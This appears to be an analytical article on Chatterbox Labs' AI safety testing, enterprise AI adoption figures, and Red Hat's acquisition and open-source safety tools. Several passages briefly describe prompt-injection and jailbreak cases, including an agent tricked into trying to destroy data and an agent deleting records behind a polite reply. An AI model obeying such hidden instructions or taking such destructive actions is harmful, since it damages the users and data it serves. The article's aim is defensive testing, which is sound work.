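Starting from the use is sound advice, because the same answer can be fine in one place and dangerous in another. A hospital pharmacist may need a chatbot to give the fatal dose of a drug, but a shop's customer service bot should never do so. Battersby and Beltramo start with a company's written AI policies. Someone works out which risks the policies cover and which of them apply to a particular agent (an AI system that can take actions, such as querying a database). Engineers then build tests for those risks, fix what fails and test again. By this standard, Chatterbox Labs' December 2024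 ranking, which used the same eight categories for every model, could help a buyer make a shortlist but not a final choice. The method also has a gap, since a policy covers only the risks its writers thought of.

The advice to distrust vendors applies to Chatterbox Labs too. Coleman and Battersby sold testing, their firm also sold guardrails, and all five pieces of advice give customers reasons to buy tests. The advice can still be right, but a buyer should ask a tester for the same evidence they would ask of any other vendor, such as the number of prompts and the judge's error rates.

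EMARKETER's summary justifies continuous testing on the grounds that AI is non-deterministic, meaning that the same prompt can get different answers. That is a reason to try each prompt several times. A better reason to keep testing is that developers update their models, companies connect them to new data and attackers find new tricks. Frequent tests also bring false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong will raise two or three a year, so a company needs a way to recheck a bad result before it shuts anything down.

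Layers help most when they fail in different ways. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of harmful requests and a filter misses 10 percent of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 0.5 percent of harmful requests succeed. But if disguises that get past the model also get past the filter half the time, 2.5 percent succeed. So a control that doesn't rely on reading the conversation is especially useful. In an example from Red Hat, a malicious prompt tricks an agent into trying to destroy data, and a separate policy check blocks the command before it reaches the database.

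Switching to a smaller model could save a lot of money. If a big model costs $10 per 1,000 requests and a small one $1, a company with five million requests a month would save $45,000 a month, and $20,000 of testing would pay for itself in about two weeks. A smaller model isn't necessarily riskier. PRISM Eval, for example, needed more attempts to break Amazon's Nova Pro than the more capable Nova Premier. The company would still have to check that the small model did the job well.

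### Does weak security hold back adoption?

"Enterprise adoption is only like 10% today," Coleman told The Register. He asked how AI could become the $4 trillion market that the consulting firm McKinsey predicted if developers kept releasing products that people didn't know were safe. EMARKETER cited his figure alongside a survey by Bain, another consulting firm, in which 95 percent of US companies used generative AI to some extent, up from 83 percent a year earlier.

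Both figures could be right if Coleman meant production, the regular use of AI in a company's operations, and Bain counted any use. Out of 100 companies, 95 might have staff who use a chatbot or a team running a pilot, while only ten rely on AI in their daily business. Coleman may instead have meant the share of projects that reach production. If every company tried 20 projects and put two into production, that share would be 10 percent, even though every company would have AI in production. He gives neither a definition nor a source in his quoted remarks, so the 10 percent is best read as a rough impression.

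It looks too low for large companies in 2026. Sinch, a company that sells communications services, found in a survey that 62 percent of enterprises had AI agents in production, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Agents are generally riskier than chatbots because they can act, so doubts about safety evidently haven't kept most of these companies from deploying them.

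However, 74 percent had rolled back or shut down an agent after deploying it. If both figures cover the same companies, at least 12 percent had withdrawn an agent and had none left in production. This gives some support to a weaker version of Coleman's claim, that companies put AI into use before they know enough about it. Even so, 98 percent were increasing their investment.

Well-governed companies had more rollbacks, at 81 percent, though one might expect them to have fewer if poor governance were the main obstacle. The survey came with a plausible explanation, that these companies can see when something breaks. If 90 percent of companies in both groups had a faulty agent, and well-governed companies noticed nine in ten of the faults while the rest noticed seven in ten, the rollback rates would be 81 and 63 percent, even though governance had prevented no faults. So the higher rate doesn't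 show that governance is useless, but it doesn't support Coleman's argument either.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also found that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicted success better than spending or mature governance did. Chatterbox Labs, which sold safety testing, found that the obstacle was a lack of it. Red Hat has since called trust and safety "the primary blockers to AI adoption" for many enterprises, in an article about its own safety tools that gives no figures for this. None of these companies is a neutral judge of what is holding its customers back.

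Other publications give different explanations. The Information blames failed pilots on poor adoption, privacy problems and uses that didn't suit the technology, while executives are under pressure to show a return. An article in Fortune (2026) names stalled decisions, unclear ownership and competing priorities as the biggest obstacles.

Safety testing would do little for a tool that nobody wants. Suppose that, of 100 stalled pilots, 40 were a poor fit, 30 earned too little, 15 had no clear owner and 15 lacked evidence of safety. Perfect testing could restart at most 15, and fewer if it found some of them unsafe. Settling the question would take real figures of this kind, which no one seems to have published.

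Evidence also suggests that companies adopt AI without much testing. EMARKETER cites figures from IAB, an advertising trade body, showing that only 21 percent were building testing, validation and risk mitigation into their adoption plans and 13 percent ran regular audits for bias. That is a good reason to worry about safety, but it weakens the idea that companies wait for proof of safety before adopting AI. Weak security and governance probably delay some projects, especially in regulated industries such as banking, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause.

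Battersby's view of the problem has shifted a little. In August 2026, he said in IT Brew's *Red Hat launches ‘asago’ open-source community* that good safety tools now existed but organisations struggled with "slow processes" for turning AI policies into working software. This is closer to Fortune's explanation than to Coleman's.

### The sale to Red Hat

Red Hat had already closed its purchase of Chatterbox Labs when it announced the deal on 16 December 2025, according to CRN's *Red Hat Promises AI Safety Boost Through Chatterbox Labs Acquisition*. The companies did not disclose the terms. FOSS Force's *Red Hat Goes Shopping for AI Safety, Comes Home With Chatterbox Labs* estimates that Chatterbox Labs had fewer than 25 employees.

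Red Hat wanted the firm's tests and guardrails for Red Hat AI, its platform for running models on a company's own servers or in the cloud. Much like Coleman, Red Hat reasoned that risk and compliance teams want evidence before they let a pilot go into production. It also pointed to the firm's research on agents, which included detecting when a model triggers an action through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An agent can write a polite reply while deleting a customer's records, and a judge that reads only the reply would miss the deletion.

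In his statement on the sale, published by Red Hat, Battersby said that "we cannot allow safety to become a proprietary black box". His own product, AIMI, partly fit that description, since only clients could read its source code and it was still proprietary when Red Hat bought it. Red Hat planned to make the technology open source "over time" but gave no date. That would let anyone read, run and change the code.

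Both men moved to Red Hat. Battersby is now its AI Safety and Model Evaluation Architect and builds open-source safety tools. Coleman's current job is less clear. FOSS Force reported that his LinkedIn profile read "AI @ Red Hat" from December 2025, and limited searches found nothing later. FOSS Force also dates his time as chief executive from 2013, a year before he joined the board.

### What has Red Hat released?

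Red Hat has put some of Chatterbox Labs' testing methods into its products and apparently into public code, but limited searches found no announcement that it had open-sourced all of AIMI.

The clearest link is Red Hat AI 3.4, which Red Hat announced in May 2026. Its automated safety tests use "technology from Chatterbox Labs" and Garak, NVIDIA's open-source program for testing language models for weaknesses. The tests use increasingly complex jailbreaks, much as AIMI did. Red Hat released them as a technology preview, which means customers can try them before the company fully supports them.

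Red Hat's *Update Garak dependency in llama-stack-provider-trustyai-garak image to use midstream fork*, an undated ticket in the company's issue tracker from before the May launch, describes the engineers' plan for this. NVIDIA's version of Garak lacked what the ticket calls the "Chatterbox-specific security logic", a classification of harms and a set of attack strategies. Red Hat was short of time, so its engineers added this logic to a fork, a separately maintained copy, instead of first offering it to NVIDIA. The ticket gives the fork's location on GitHub, where developers share code, so part of the promise to open the technology has probably been kept. However, the engineers may have rewritten AIMI's methods for Garak instead of publishing AIMI's original code.

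In a second ticket, Red Hat proposes a standalone package that includes the Chatterbox tests, so people could run them without the rest of the platform. The ticket was marked unresolved, and it isn't clear whether Red Hat has released the package since. AIMI's tests for predictive AI, such as the fairness checks on a lender's model, don't appear in either ticket.

Red Hat AI 3.5 followed on 10 September 2026. Its launch material describes safety tests that run through Garak and EvalHub, Red Hat's tool for evaluating models, but doesn't mention Chatterbox Labs or AIMI. The release probably still includes Chatterbox's methods. The engineers had planned to deliver the Chatterbox tests by running Garak inside a system called Kubeflow Pipelines (KFP), and *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, a chapter of the 3.5 manual, describes a test that runs through a component called "garak-kfp".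 The tests could still be different, even if they run the same way.

The link between AIMI and asago is weaker still. Red Hat launched the open-source project asago (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration) in August 2026 with partners including Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research and the Alan Turing Institute. The software is meant to read an organisation's AI policies, identify the risks, generate tests for them and recommend guardrails where a system fails. For example, if a bank's policy forbids its customer service agent to reveal account details, asago would generate attempts to extract them, propose a filter if any worked, and record which policy clause the filter relates to.

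That is close to what Battersby and Coleman recommended in 2025, and Battersby speaks publicly for the project. But Red Hat's launch announcement doesn't mention AIMI, and Battersby's article mentions it only in his biography. Since asago is designed to start its tests through EvalHub, it could run the Chatterbox-derived tests, but Red Hat hasn't said that it does.

It is also too early to know whether asago works. Red Hat expects it to cut deployment times from months to days, but at launch the project was still being set up. People could already try some of the code, including a tool that maps policies to risks and midojo, a program that tests whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Grace Trinidad, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that no one could yet call any of the competing industry projects superior.

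### Can the testing still be independent?

The sale weakened the firm's claim to independence. Red Hat's platform includes guardrails, and its parent company, IBM, makes the Granite language models. Red Hat therefore has a reason to favor harsh tests, which encourage customers to use guardrails, but also a reason to favor lenient ones, which make IBM's models and the others it offers look better.

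Red Hat also publishes Garak scores for models in its own catalogue. According to Red Hat, version 3.5 added more than 20 models, including some from Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes Garak, one of the model families and the guardrail software that Red Hat includes. There is no evidence that either company has skewed a result, but a buyer following Battersby and Coleman's advice wouldn't rely on either company's own assurances.

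Chatterbox Labs always had such interests, given its guardrail business and its ties to Amazon. Red Hat can fairly say that it did not build most of the models it tests. Red Hat has argued that testers who are separate from the teams that build a model can find problems those teams overlook. A large company can maintain that separation, but it is much less convincing when the model is IBM's.

The best reply to the objection is that open code lets outsiders check, which they couldn't do with AIMI in 2024. A university team could run the same attacks on Granite and a rival model, have people label a sample of the answers, and see whether the judge's scores were more lenient for Granite.

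Even with open code, Red Hat would still choose which models to test and which results to publish. Publishing the test prompts would also encourage the overfitting that Chatterbox Labs tried to prevent by hiding its own prompts from Amazon. A sensible compromise is to publish the attack methods and the judge but generate new prompts for each test, which Red Hat already has a tool to do automatically. Outsiders' scores would then differ slightly from Red Hat's, but a large and consistent gap in favour of IBM's models would be hard to explain away.
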